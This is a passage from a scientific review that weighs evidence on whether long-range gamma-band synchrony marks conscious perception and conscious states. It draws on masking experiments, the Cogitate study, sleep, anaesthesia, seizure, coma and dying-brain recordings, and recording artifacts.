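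### Words recorded from inside the skull

In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009), Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues describe a similar experiment with ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains. A word appeared for 29 milliseconds after a mask, and on some trials a second mask followed and hid it. The patients had to judge whether the word was emotional. They did well when the word was visible and performed at chance when it was hidden. As in the 2007 experiment, the researchers subtracted the activity recorded on trials with a blank screen.

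Between 100 and 200 milliseconds after they appeared, masked words raised gamma power (50–100 Hz), and visible words did not raise it significantly more. After that, the response to masked words faded, while the response to visible words grew and spread toward the front of the brain. Gamma power therefore rose early without awareness, and its later growth accompanied awareness.

Across 1,283 pairs of electrodes, visible words increased phase synchrony in the beta band (13–30 Hz) between 300 and 500 milliseconds. Synchrony at 50–100 Hz did not increase, even though power in that range rose strongly. Beta power fell as beta synchrony rose, so a stronger signal can't explain the increase in synchrony. The increase also appeared in the 72 pairs whose electrodes lay in opposite hemispheres.

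This result surprised Gaillard and colleagues, because computer simulations of the global workspace had linked conscious access to gamma oscillations, in some cases at around 40 Hz. They suggest that conduction delays explain it. A signal takes perhaps 5 to 15 milliseconds to travel between distant areas, and such delays disrupt a slow rhythm less than a fast one. A constant delay would not lower the PLV, but a delay that varied by 5 milliseconds from trial to trial would make the phase difference vary by a quarter of a cycle at 50 Hz and by only a tenth of a cycle at 20 Hz.

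Gaillard and colleagues found nothing specific to visible words before 150 milliseconds, whereas Melloni and colleagues found their burst at 80 to 130 milliseconds. The two results are hard to reconcile, but the intracranial electrodes in Gaillard and colleagues' study covered only part of the brain. Only two of the ten patients had electrodes in the frontal lobe, and very few electrode pairs linked the front of the brain with the back, as many of the scalp connections in Melloni and colleagues' 2007 study did. The intracranial electrodes might therefore have missed a brief burst between the frontal and occipital lobes, but they are less likely to have missed strong gamma synchrony throughout the brain.

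The late beta synchrony, at 300 to 500 milliseconds, may reflect the judgement about the word's emotional meaning rather than awareness of the word, because patients could do the task only when they saw the word. Gaillard and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the patients also tried hard on masked trials and took at least as long to respond. Their effort on those trials doesn't rule out the possibility that the synchrony reflects successful judgement.

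Later intracranial studies have mostly added evidence about power. In *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex in the emergence of visual awareness*, patients looked at barely visible striped patches. High-gamma power in the prefrontal cortex began to differ between seen and unseen patches after about 230 milliseconds. Stockart and colleagues also describe a masking experiment in which category-selective sites, mostly in higher visual areas, responded more strongly at 30–70 Hz to images that patients recognised, starting about 150 milliseconds after the image appeared. They conclude from studies of this kind that the earliest steps of visual processing, which include gamma activity, occur whether or not the person perceives the stimulus. These findings give little support to a very early gamma marker of awareness, although measurements of power at individual sites cannot rule out synchrony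 between them.

### Clearer images, prior knowledge and tasks

Higher gamma power for seen stimuli may reflect a prerequisite or a consequence of awareness. Cohen (2024) points out that processes that follow perception can lead researchers to overestimate how much of the brain supports consciousness.

Asking people to press a button on every trial doesn't solve the problem, because pressing "not seen" doesn't require holding an image in memory. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change awareness without changing image quality, and to change the task without changing awareness.

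In *Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex*, Aru, Axmacher and colleagues (2012) made pictures easier to see in two ways. Six epilepsy patients looked at noisy pictures, most of which contained a person, for 150 milliseconds each. Some pictures had less noise, which gave the visual cortex better evidence. The patients had also studied clear versions of half the pictures beforehand, so they knew what to expect. Both changes made patients report seeing a person more often, and by a similar amount. If gamma power reflected conscious perception, both changes should have raised it.

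Seven electrodes in five of the patients responded selectively to pictures containing people. Reducing the noise raised 70–150 Hz power at six of them. Prior knowledge had no reliable effect at any of the seven. Gamma power seems to have followed the evidence in the image rather than how much of it people saw.

However, when Aru and colleagues compared trials with equally noisy pictures, gamma power was still higher at five of the seven electrodes when the patient reported seeing the person. They had anticipated this, because a chance improvement in processing or a slightly easier picture can raise both gamma power and the likelihood of seeing the person. Someone who believes gamma reflects awareness could reply that prior knowledge made patients more willing to say they had seen a person, without changing what they saw. This is less plausible because patients rarely reported a person in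 pictures without one, but the comparison covers only seven electrodes.

Perry (2016), in *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence*, recruited 25 healthy people and used MEG to compare gamma amplitude at 50–90 Hz in their visual cortex across equally noisy images. Perry adjusted the scrambling of face images for each person so that they would detect a face almost never, half the time or almost always. The adjustment kept overall contrast and the balance of coarse and fine detail the same.

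At the threshold level, gamma amplitude did not differ significantly between faces that people saw and faces that they missed. It rose as the images became clearer, even between two sets of trials on which people saw no face. The analysis included 20 people for the left hemisphere and 17 for the right. Perry calculated that these numbers were enough to detect large effects of awareness but perhaps not small ones. In the left hemisphere, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 2 percentage points, while clearer images produced differences of up to 2.6 points.

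Perry also notes that people always saw something, even if it was only a scrambled pattern. In most studies that linked gamma to awareness, people either noticed a target or missed it. Gamma amplitude might therefore depend on whether a stimulus reaches awareness at all, rather than on whether a person recognises a face in it.

Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014), in *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*, separated awareness of a stimulus from its relevance to the task. In their main experiment, 32 people watched a grid of short lines surrounded by a ring of red disks. Every second or so the lines changed direction, and on 40 per cent of these changes they formed a square. For the first ten minutes, their only task was to watch for a disk that dimmed. Afterwards, a questionnaire showed that half had not noticed the squares.

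The questionnaire alerted everybody to the squares. When people repeated the disk task, all of them noticed the shapes, although they still had no reason to respond to them. In the last part of the experiment, they had to watch the lines for an occasional diamond, which made shapes relevant to the task. The display was the same throughout, so Pitts and colleagues could compare squares that people did not notice, squares that they noticed but did not need for the task, and squares that were relevant to it.

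Squares increased gamma amplitude at 30–40 Hz only in the last part of the experiment, about 400 milliseconds after they appeared. Squares that people noticed while watching the disks produced no significant increase. The researchers found the same pattern for the P3, a late positive wave in the EEG that many had considered a sign of consciousness. They conclude that the gamma increase and the P3 both reflect what people do with a stimulus after perceiving it.

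One objection is that people watching the disks may have seen the squares only occasionally or faintly. Pitts and colleagues ran further experiments to control for differences in spatial attention, and these also showed no gamma increase for irrelevant shapes. Their analysis could also have missed a different gamma response to squares that people merely noticed. They had chosen the time and frequency to analyse from the average of all conditions, and because the task-relevant squares produced the largest response, this choice favoured the kind of gamma those squares produced.

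These three studies are good evidence that a rise in local gamma power is not a reliable sign of awareness. They provide much less evidence about global gamma synchrony, because they did not measure it. In the introduction to the 2012 study, Melloni, Singer and their co-authors contrast local gamma activity, which can occur unconsciously, with the coordinated activity of widely separated areas. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure.

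| Study | Participants and method | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries and colleagues (1997) | Awake cats, electrodes in visual cortex | Synchrony within visual cortex | Higher for the perceived image |
| Rodriguez and colleagues (1999) | 10 people, EEG | Synchrony between distant sites | Higher when people saw a face |
| Melloni and colleagues | 15 people, EEG | Power and long-distance synchrony | Early gamma synchrony higher for visible words, power unchanged |
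| Doesburg and colleagues | 9 people, EEG | Power and long-distance synchrony | Both rose before people reported a new image |
| Gaillard and colleagues | 10 patients, intracranial EEG | Power and synchrony between sites | Late gamma power higher for visible words, but synchrony rose in the beta band |
| Aru and colleagues | 6 patients, intracranial EEG | Power | Followed image quality, not prior knowledge |
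| Perry | 25 people, MEG | Amplitude | No difference between seen and missed faces at threshold |
| Pitts and colleagues | 32 people in the main experiment, EEG | Amplitude | Rose only when the shapes mattered to the task |

### The Cogitate study

The largest test of gamma synchrony between brain areas came from an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on what would count against each theory. The Cogitate consortium brought together supporters of IIT and GNWT, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 people. Of these, 102 took part in MEG, 34 were patients with intracranial electrodes, and 120 had functional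 MRI, which tracks blood oxygen and is too slow to follow a gamma rhythm.

Participants saw faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like symbols, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to press a button when they saw particular targets, such as one face and one object. Letters and symbols were irrelevant in blocks with those targets, and faces and objects were irrelevant in other blocks. All the images were easy to see. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant ones too.

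The study therefore tested each theory by looking for activity that must be present whenever somebody sees something if the theory is true, rather than by comparing seen with unseen stimuli. The absence of that activity would count against the theory.

One of the three predictions tested concerned where the brain holds information about what a person sees. In the intracranial data, a computer program could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using activity from the back of the cortex, and with about 70 per cent accuracy using activity from the prefrontal cortex. The direction a face was pointing showed up clearly at the back of the brain but barely or not at all at the front. This is a problem for GNWT because people were conscious of the direction too.

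IIT's supporters also predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would continue for as long as the image remained. High-gamma power lasted that long at 25 of 657 electrodes. GNWT's supporters predicted a burst in the prefrontal cortex when the image appeared and another when it disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern in the planned analysis.

The remaining predictions were about synchrony. IIT's supporters predicted that areas that respond selectively to faces or objects would stay synchronised in the gamma band with V1 and V2, the earliest visual areas, throughout the experience. GNWT's supporters predicted brief gamma or beta synchrony between the selective areas and the prefrontal cortex, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the image appeared. The consortium tested both predictions with the PPC, using intracranial EEG and the MEG recordings of 65 people whose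 data had not been used to develop the analysis. For face-selective sites, for example, it subtracted synchrony on object trials from synchrony on face trials.

The results matched neither theory's prediction. In the intracranial recordings, the selective sites synchronised with V1 and V2, but only at 2–25 Hz and for less than 0.75 seconds. They showed no content-specific synchrony with the prefrontal cortex in the predicted period. MEG detected synchrony between face-selective areas and both V1/V2 and the prefrontal cortex, but it was again early and confined to 2–25 Hz. Most of these low-frequency effects came from the evoked response, the wave of activity that follows each image at a fixed delay, so they may not reflect communication between the areas.

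Ferrante and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors. Here a Bayes factor of 4 means that the data are four times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one, and values between 1 and 3 are weak evidence for no effect. The values ranged from 1.15 to 4.9 for intracranial synchrony with V1 and V2, and from 2.62 to 5.32 for intracranial synchrony with the prefrontal cortex. All the values for gamma synchrony in MEG exceeded 3. The evidence against the predicted synchrony is therefore moderate at best, and some of the intracranial tests were nearly uninformative.

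Because noise makes phase hard to estimate, the consortium tried another measure, which it had not planned as a test of the theories. This measure detects whether signal strength at two sites rises and falls together after the evoked response is removed. In the intracranial data, face-selective and object-selective sites were briefly coupled with the prefrontal cortex in the gamma range, within the period that GNWT predicts. Object-selective sites were also coupled with V1 and V2, but more briefly than IIT predicts.

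This effect is encouraging for GNWT, but it isn't gamma phase synchrony. Ferrante and colleagues mapped it for faces electrode by electrode, using frequencies of 70–120 Hz, where the signal mostly follows local firing. The simplest interpretation is that neurons in both places increased their firing at the same time.

Defenders of IIT can argue that the intracranial test was unfair because only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the missing synchrony, but they still consider the missing synchrony the study's most direct challenge to IIT. The shortage of electrodes is only a partial defence, because sustained gamma synchrony was also absent from the MEG recordings, which covered the whole head, though MEG can miss faint, fast rhythms.

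The result has less bearing on the hypothesis that consciousness depends on global gamma synchrony. Ferrante and colleagues remark that synchrony theory does not share IIT's prediction about connectivity. IIT predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex, while the 2007 experiment found a burst across the brain that lasted about a tenth of a second. The absence of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex does not rule out a brief global burst. Also, subtracting object trials from face trials removes any synchrony that is equally strong for both, so the analysis would have cancelled out a burst of global synchrony that was the same whatever the person saw.

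But the study doesn't support the gamma hypothesis either. The consortium examined frequencies up to 100 Hz in MEG and 180 Hz in the intracranial data, and found content-specific phase synchrony only below 25 Hz. Taken with the beta synchrony found for visible words in 2009, this suggests that when distant areas coordinate their timing during perception, they mostly do so at frequencies below gamma. An early gamma burst remains possible, but confirming it would require a replication with the time and frequency fixed in advance, recordings from the front and back of the brain together, and no need for participants to report what they see.

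Recordings from single neurons would also help, since they can show directly whether cells in two areas fire in synchrony. The consortium had no such recordings, but when it published its results in April 2025, a separate adversarial collaboration was still conducting animal studies that could provide them.

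## Recordings in sleep, anaesthesia, seizures and dying brains

Testing the level claim requires comparing long-range gamma synchrony during waking with synchrony during sleep, anaesthesia and other conditions that change or remove experience. Many studies of these conditions measure only gamma power.

### Sleep

In deep non-REM sleep, large slow waves dominate the EEG, and people woken from it often say they were experiencing nothing. In REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, the EEG looks more like that of an awake person, and most vivid dreams occur then. If long-range gamma synchrony marks the level of consciousness, it should be high in waking and REM sleep and low in deep non-REM sleep.

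Gamma power roughly follows this pattern. It usually falls in deep sleep and stays fairly high in REM sleep, according to *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (Ping, Guan and colleagues, 2025). But gamma does not vanish in deep sleep. *Human Gamma Oscillations during Slow Wave Sleep* describes recordings from inside the skulls of 20 people with epilepsy. Bursts at 30–50 Hz and 60–120 Hz recurred in every region, in time with the slow waves, although coherence between sites fell quickly with distance. *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks* offers an explanation. During the active phase of each slow wave, neurons come close to their firing threshold, and cortical networks in this state tend to produce fast rhythms whether or not the animal is awake.

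Synchrony between areas does not follow the expected pattern. Pablo Torterolo's group in Uruguay measured it in cats, using electrodes on the surface of the cortex. Castro, Falconi and colleagues (2013), in *Coherent neocortical 40‐Hz oscillations are not present during REM sleep*, found high coherence at 30–45 Hz in alert cats and moderate coherence in quiet waking and deep sleep. In REM sleep there was practically none anywhere between 30 and 100 Hz. (Coherence is similar to the PLV, except that moments when the rhythms are strong count for more.)

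In *EEG 40 Hz Coherence Decreases in REM Sleep and Ketamine Model* (2019), Castro-Zaballa, Cavelli and colleagues made the same comparison in five cats and also tested the anaesthetic ketamine, at a dose too low to put them to sleep. The results below come from one cat with electrodes over the motor and visual cortices. Coherence is on a transformed scale that starts at 0 and can exceed 1.

| State | Gamma power, motor cortex | Gamma power, visual cortex | Coherence between them |
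|---|---|---|---|
| Alert waking | 75.8 | 57.4 | 0.91 |
| Quiet waking | 26.7 | 8.4 | 0.18 |
| Deep sleep | 15.8 | 5.8 | 0.15 |
| REM sleep | 19.6 | 10.2 | 0.02 |
| Low-dose ketamine | 25.5 | 9.8 | 0.01 |

Gamma power was higher in REM sleep than in deep sleep at both sites, but the coherence between the two sites almost disappeared. Areas closer together kept more coherence. In another cat, coherence between the somatosensory and parietal cortex was 0.48 in both REM and deep sleep.

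Coherence also dropped steeply when the cats relaxed. In the cat shown here, it fell from 0.91 to 0.18, close to the value for deep sleep. In another cat, it was lower in quiet waking (0.41) than in deep sleep (0.53). A relaxed cat is presumably still conscious, so long-range gamma coherence seems to track alertness better than it tracks consciousness.

The group's recordings from rats partly agree. Mondino, Cavelli and colleagues (2020), in *Power and Coherence in the EEG of the Rat*, found less coherence at high gamma frequencies in REM sleep than in waking for most pairs of sites, though muscle activity may have contributed to the waking signal. Gamma coherence between the visual areas of the two hemispheres was lower in REM sleep than in deep sleep. Castro-Zaballa and colleagues cite similar losses of coherence in human REM sleep, and a finding that coherence in lucid dreams, in which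 people know they are dreaming, falls between that of ordinary REM sleep and that of waking.

If dreams are conscious experiences, these results suggest that consciousness does not require strong gamma synchrony between distant areas. They also seem to conflict with Llinás's theory, in which the 40 Hz rhythm continues through dreams. However, his theory concerns loops between the thalamus and the cortex, and these electrodes recorded only from the cortex.

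The argument assumes that cats dream during REM sleep, as people do. Each measurement was also averaged over 100 seconds, which could have hidden a few short episodes of synchrony. The raw recordings make this less likely. In alert cats, bursts of gamma appeared at both sites together, whereas in REM sleep the bursts were smaller and came at different times at the two sites.

A defender of the level claim could restrict it to the clear-headed consciousness of waking life, since most dreamers accept absurd events without question. The intermediate coherence in lucid dreams fits this narrower claim. But gamma synchrony would then be a correlate of only one kind of consciousness, since people who dream uncritically are still having experiences.

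### Unresponsive people who dream

People under anaesthesia who don't respond to a voice or a touch may still be conscious, though studies often treat them as unconscious. Ping and colleagues distinguish three conditions, and an unresponsive person could be in any of them. In connected consciousness, people are aware of their surroundings. In disconnected consciousness, they have experiences but are unaware of their surroundings, as in a dream. In the third condition, they have no experience.

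In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave 18 volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine, six people to each drug, until they stopped responding. The three groups were in the same state by the usual behavioural test. After waking, all six people given ketamine described vivid dreams, while no one given propofol or xenon reported any experience. Kordas (2026) notes in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* that the cortex of the ketamine group also still produced complex responses to stimulation.

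Six people are too few to show that propofol abolishes experience. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* describes a later experiment in which 4 of 11 people interviewed after propofol reported dream-like experiences. If that were the true rate, a group of six would contain no dreamers about 7 per cent of the time ((7/11)⁶ ≈ 0.07). In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers woke volunteers from propofol, the sedative dexmedetomidine or non-REM sleep and interviewed them immediately. Most had been having experiences while unresponsive.

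Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026), in *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, reviewed 157 studies and found that the rate of reported dreaming depends greatly on the method. In experiments with volunteers, between 0 and 77 per cent of people recalled dreams after propofol, and between 44 and 100 per cent after ketamine. Large clinical trials, which used various anaesthetics, typically found dreams in only 3 to 8 per cent of patients. Rates were higher when people were interviewed immediately, which suggests that they forget many dreams by the time of later interviews.

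Ketamine wears off slowly, so some of the dreams people report after it may have occurred during recovery. In the experiment with the 11 propofol interviews, researchers could not interview the unresponsive ketamine group straight away because the volunteers were still under the drug's influence. Even so, ketamine probably leaves more experience intact than propofol does, but neither unresponsiveness nor a lack of memories establishes that a person was unconscious.

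### Propofol, xenon and ketamine

Gamma power usually falls under propofol, but Ping and colleagues mention studies in which it rose at 25–40 Hz. They attribute the conflicting results to differences in anaesthetic depth and frequency band, and to contamination by muscle and eye movements.

Evidence about long-range synchrony under propofol is mixed too. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Windows to Consciousness*, pooled six studies of several anaesthetics, with 97 participants, and found weaker connections between the front and back of the brain under anaesthesia. But the analysis combined different kinds of recording and was not specific to gamma. They also describe an analysis of monkey recordings in which propofol strengthened the coupling between a frontal area and a parietal area that have dense direct connections. The result may depend on which pairs of areas researchers choose.

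The xenon recordings provide little evidence about gamma. *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia* analyses EEG from 14 volunteers given one of the three drugs, and again only people in the ketamine group reported experiences. Five people received xenon, and the analysis examined patterns of activity across the whole brain, not gamma synchrony.

Ketamine tends to maintain or increase gamma power, but in the five cats it reduced gamma coherence between distant areas to about the level of REM sleep, and below that level in some pairs of areas. The cats were awake with their eyes open, although after the higher doses they stopped following the experimenters with their gaze. A sound that normally alerted them and raised their coherence did not change it under ketamine. Coherence began to recover after about two hours.

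Castro-Zaballa and colleagues cite a rat experiment in which a much larger, anaesthetic dose of ketamine also reduced coherence across the gamma range. In a human study, gamma coherence instead increased as ketamine took effect, but the study compared frontal scalp electrodes that were close together, so the increase may reflect local synchrony.

Ketamine, the drug most consistently linked to dreams under anaesthesia, thus seems to weaken long-range gamma synchrony, at least in animals. This fits the findings from REM sleep and counts against treating such synchrony as necessary for experience. The argument is incomplete because the dream reports come from people and the clearest coherence measurements come from cats and rats. Researchers could settle the question by recording from widely separated areas inside the brains of people under ketamine and then asking them what they had experienced.

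The order of the states also depends on the measure. *Loss of consciousness is related to hyper-correlated gamma-band activity* reports how closely gamma amplitude rose and fell together across brain areas in four macaques under anaesthesia and ten sleeping patients with electrodes in their brains. The Cogitate consortium examined the same general kind of coupling in its unplanned test. The coupling was intermediate in quiet waking and excessive when consciousness was lost. Ping and colleagues also describe intermediate values in REM sleep and under ketamine. Amplitude coupling therefore groups dreaming with waking, while phase-based coherence in cats separates them. Gamma coupling does not simply increase with consciousness on either measure.

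### A more uniform gamma network in monkeys

Yanagawa, Chao and colleagues (2013), in *Large-Scale Information Flow in Conscious and Unconscious States*, came close to finding long-range gamma synchrony without experience. They placed 128 electrodes over the left hemisphere of each of four macaques and recorded while the animals were awake and under a mixture of ketamine and the sedative medetomidine. They also recorded two of the monkeys under propofol and during natural sleep.

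Yanagawa and colleagues calculated Granger causality for every pair of sites at frequencies from 6 to 100 Hz. This measure tests whether adding one site's past activity improves a prediction of another site's activity based on that site's own past. They then trained a computer program to tell waking from anaesthesia using the results, and examined which frequencies it relied on.

Stronger interactions at 12–32 Hz led the program to classify a recording as awake, while stronger interactions at 6–10 Hz and 34–100 Hz led it to choose anaesthetised. The gamma part of the pattern peaked at 44 Hz, extended across most pairs of regions and had almost no preferred direction. A similar pattern appeared in the combined data from ketamine–medetomidine, propofol and sleep. The researchers suggest that gamma activity becomes globally uniform in unconsciousness, perhaps because slow waves throughout the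 cortex make neurons fire at the same moments.

The method could detect only stationary interactions, which stay the same over time. Yanagawa and colleagues fitted a single model to 600 pieces of recording, each 200 milliseconds long, for a total of two minutes. An awake brain might have just as much gamma synchrony, but in brief episodes that link different areas from one moment to the next, and the model would largely miss these. The 2007 masking experiment found such short bursts, so the monkey study does not contradict it.

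Yanagawa and colleagues also could not rule out that a third area drove both areas in a pair. They measured Granger causality, which is not the same as phase synchrony. They counted the monkeys as unconscious once the animals stopped responding to touch, but some of those given ketamine may have been dreaming. The study is good evidence that steady, widespread gamma interaction does not guarantee wakefulness, but weaker evidence that global gamma synchrony can occur without experience.

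*Illuminating consciousness*, a 2026 review, goes too far when it concludes that gamma synchrony during anaesthesia and dreamless sleep rules out gamma oscillations as a neural correlate of consciousness. Much of the gamma activity in those states is local, and the evidence for synchrony between distant areas depends heavily on the method used.

### Seizures and brain injuries

Seizures can greatly increase synchrony while awareness fails. In 2009 Marie Arthuis and colleagues studied temporal lobe seizures in 12 patients with electrodes deep in their brains. Activity in the thalamus and the parietal cortex became more strongly correlated with activity elsewhere when patients lost awareness than when they kept it.

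This is a serious problem for the idea that more synchrony means more consciousness. But the researchers analysed a broad range of frequencies together, so the result does not show that gamma synchrony was excessive. In the absence seizures common in children, the rhythm that spreads across the cortex is only about 3 Hz. Gamma activity often occurs at the start of a seizure, but it may be confined to the area where the seizure begins. Some patients may also have been aware but unable to respond.

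One reply is that consciousness requires an intermediate amount of synchrony, enough to connect areas but not so much that they all do the same thing. The excessive amplitude coupling in sleep and anaesthesia fits this idea. This change makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, unless its supporters specify the acceptable range before they see the data.

Brain injury can leave a person in a coma, with closed eyes and no responses. Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state, open their eyes and cycle between sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show intermittent but repeatable signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

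In 2015 Marianna Cavinato and colleagues recorded EEG from 26 patients with disorders of consciousness during simple visual, auditory and painful stimulation. In minimally conscious patients, as in healthy people, the stimuli increased gamma coherence within the parietal lobe and between the frontal and parietal lobes. Unresponsive patients showed no significant change.

This is some of the more direct clinical support for the level claim because it concerns long-distance gamma synchrony. However, it shows a difference in how the brain reacts to a stimulus, which doesn't establish whether synchrony is present at rest. Unresponsive patients often have more extensive damage, which could remove both awareness and synchrony without one depending on the other. Patients who can react to pain may also tense muscles in the face and scalp, and the electrical activity of those muscles can look like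 gamma activity in EEG.

The diagnosis is uncertain because a group of apparently unconscious patients may include people who are aware. Ping and colleagues report that in about 15 to 25 per cent of behaviourally unresponsive patients, brain recordings show a reaction to instructions to move, although their bodies remain still. *Frontal and parietal lobes play crucial roles* reviews studies in which patients with more signs of consciousness also had stronger connections between the frontal and parietal lobes in the slower theta and alpha bands (below about 13 Hz). The loss of gamma synchrony may be just one part of a general loss of communication between brain areas.

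### Dying brains

In 2013 Jimo Borjigin and colleagues recorded from the cortex of rats before and after stopping their hearts. About ten seconds after the heart stopped, a rhythm of around 40 Hz spread across the cortex and lasted up to 20 seconds, with greater power and coherence than when the rats had been awake or anaesthetised (Shaw, 2024, *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*). Borjigin's group proposed that a similar surge might explain the vivid experiences some people describe after surviving a cardiac arrest.

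Bruce Greyson and colleagues objected that every rat had a surge, whereas only a minority of survivors report near-death experiences. Borjigin's group replied that patients vary much more than laboratory rats do, and that many may have an experience and forget it. Shaw suggests that the surge may begin in the amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, and reach electrodes on the cortex by passive electrical spread. The high coherence would then come from one source recorded at several places, not from synchrony between areas.

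*Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations* (Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same effect in four comatose patients whose families had agreed to withdraw life support. Gamma activity surged in two of the four after doctors removed the ventilator. At some frontal and central sites, gamma power rose as much as 391-fold, though from a very low baseline in at least one patient. Gamma coherence also increased within the back of the cortex and between the back of one hemisphere and the front of the other.

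Both patients with a surge had a history of seizures. A specialist found no seizure in their EEG during the last 24 hours, but an unusual discharge in an injured brain could still explain the surge. *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* reports on one more patient. After cardiac arrest, absolute gamma power fell, but gamma made up a larger share of the remaining activity. Gamma coherence was unchanged or slightly higher.

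None of these five patients survived to describe an experience. The recordings from the two with a gamma surge would support the level claim if those patients were conscious and refute it if they were not. Using the surge as evidence that they were conscious would be circular, because it assumes the level claim.

### Long-term meditators

In 2004 Antoine Lutz and colleagues compared eight Buddhist practitioners, each with at least 10,000 hours of meditation, with ten students who had practised for a week. While meditating on compassion, the practitioners produced exceptionally strong gamma activity at 25–42 Hz, which was more synchronised between distant scalp electrodes than the students' was. Even before meditating, the practitioners had relatively more gamma activity than the students.

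Everyone in this experiment was awake and conscious, so it does not test whether synchrony separates conscious from unconscious states. It suggests that long-range gamma synchrony can vary a great deal within ordinary consciousness, depending on people's mental activity. Meditation may have caused the difference, but the practitioners were also much older than the students and had lived very different lives. Subtle muscle tension may also have contributed, and stronger gamma power can itself raise measured synchrony.

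The table compares the states. The "Likely experience" entries are judgements based on reports and behaviour, and the synchrony entries combine measures that do not always agree.

| State | Likely experience | Gamma power | Long-range gamma synchrony | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert waking | Present | High | High in cats and rats | May reflect alertness |
| Quiet waking | Present | Moderate | Much lower in cats | Few animals |
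| Deep non-REM sleep | Often absent | Low, with local bursts | Moderate in cats, weak over distance in people | Some sleepers are dreaming |
| REM sleep | Usually dreams | Moderate | Very low in cats | Animals cannot report dreams |
| Propofol | Absent or dreams | Usually lower | Conflicting results | People may forget dreams |
| Xenon | None reported in small groups | Little evidence | Little evidence | Very few participants |
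| Ketamine | Often vivid dreams | Maintained or higher | Low in cats and rats | Dream reports come from people |
| Seizure with loss of awareness | Reduced or absent | Often high where it starts | Unclear, though broadband synchrony rises | Patients may be aware but unable to respond |
| Unresponsive wakefulness | Usually presumed absent | Unclear | No rise after stimuli | Some patients are covertly aware |
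| Minimally conscious state | Intermittent | Unclear | Rises after stimuli | Muscle activity |
| Dying | Unknown | Surged in 2 of 4 patients | Surged in the same 2 | No reports |
| Long-term meditators | Present | Very high | High | Muscle activity, age and way of life |

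## Recording errors, and images seen without a gamma rhythm

The brain's gamma signal is faint, so other electrical activity can hide it or be mistaken for it. An error that stays constant affects seen and unseen trials equally and mostly obscures real differences between them. An error that changes when people recognise something, or when they fall asleep, can look like a correlate of consciousness. Researchers can correct most of these errors, but the corrections can also remove real gamma activity.

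### Muscles of the head and neck

Contracting muscles produce electrical activity at roughly 20 to 300 Hz. According to *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG*, this activity peaks at 30–40 Hz in the muscle that wrinkles the brow and at 50–60 Hz in one of the chewing muscles. These muscles lie close to the scalp electrodes, whereas signals from the cortex must pass through the skull.

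Emma Whitham, Kenneth Pope and their colleagues in Adelaide began publishing measurements of this problem in 2007. They recorded EEG from healthy volunteers, temporarily paralysed them with a drug, and recorded again while a machine kept them breathing. *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* (Pope, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results from six volunteers. Between 50 and 100 Hz, muscle signals were 5 to 200 times as powerful as brain signals over much of the scalp. Contamination was lowest at the top of the head and below 20 Hz. The volunteers were resting their heads on a recliner, so contamination is probably worse when people hold their heads up.

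The paralysed volunteers were awake and could do mental tasks, so people can lose most of their scalp gamma power and remain conscious. When scalp gamma power falls during sleep or anaesthesia, part of the fall may come from relaxing muscles.

Mental effort can also tense muscles, so a difficult task could raise scalp gamma even if the brain's own gamma did not change. *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) examined this in 98 people doing mental tasks and four others who were paralysed. Muscle activity can also look like synchrony, because the signal from one muscle reaches several electrodes. In five volunteers, paralysis reduced gamma coherence at the centre of the scalp during a mental task.

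Researchers often use software to split the EEG into components and discard those that look like muscle activity. Pope and colleagues found that this worked fairly well below 30 Hz but left gamma heavily contaminated. A Laplacian transform, which estimates the current flowing out of the head beneath each electrode, gave nearly clean signals up to 100 Hz over the central scalp. Combining it with the best component method almost eliminated muscle activity everywhere.

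These methods can also lose brain signals. Discarding a component also discards any brain activity mixed into it, and the Laplacian weakens signals that are similar over a wide area, including those from deep sources. Analysing only the central scalp avoids much of the muscle activity, but it leaves out the frontal and occipital sites that matter most for a hypothesis about synchrony between distant areas.

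### Tiny eye movements

Even when people stare at a dot, their eyes make tiny jumps, called microsaccades, once or twice a second. The eye muscles produce a sharp electrical spike at the start of each jump, with much of its power in the gamma band. *Low-level and high-level modulations of fixational saccades* describes how these jumps become less frequent after an image appears, reach a minimum at about 150 milliseconds, and then rebound. The timing of the spikes varies slightly from trial to trial, so averaging gamma power across trials blurs them into a smooth rise.

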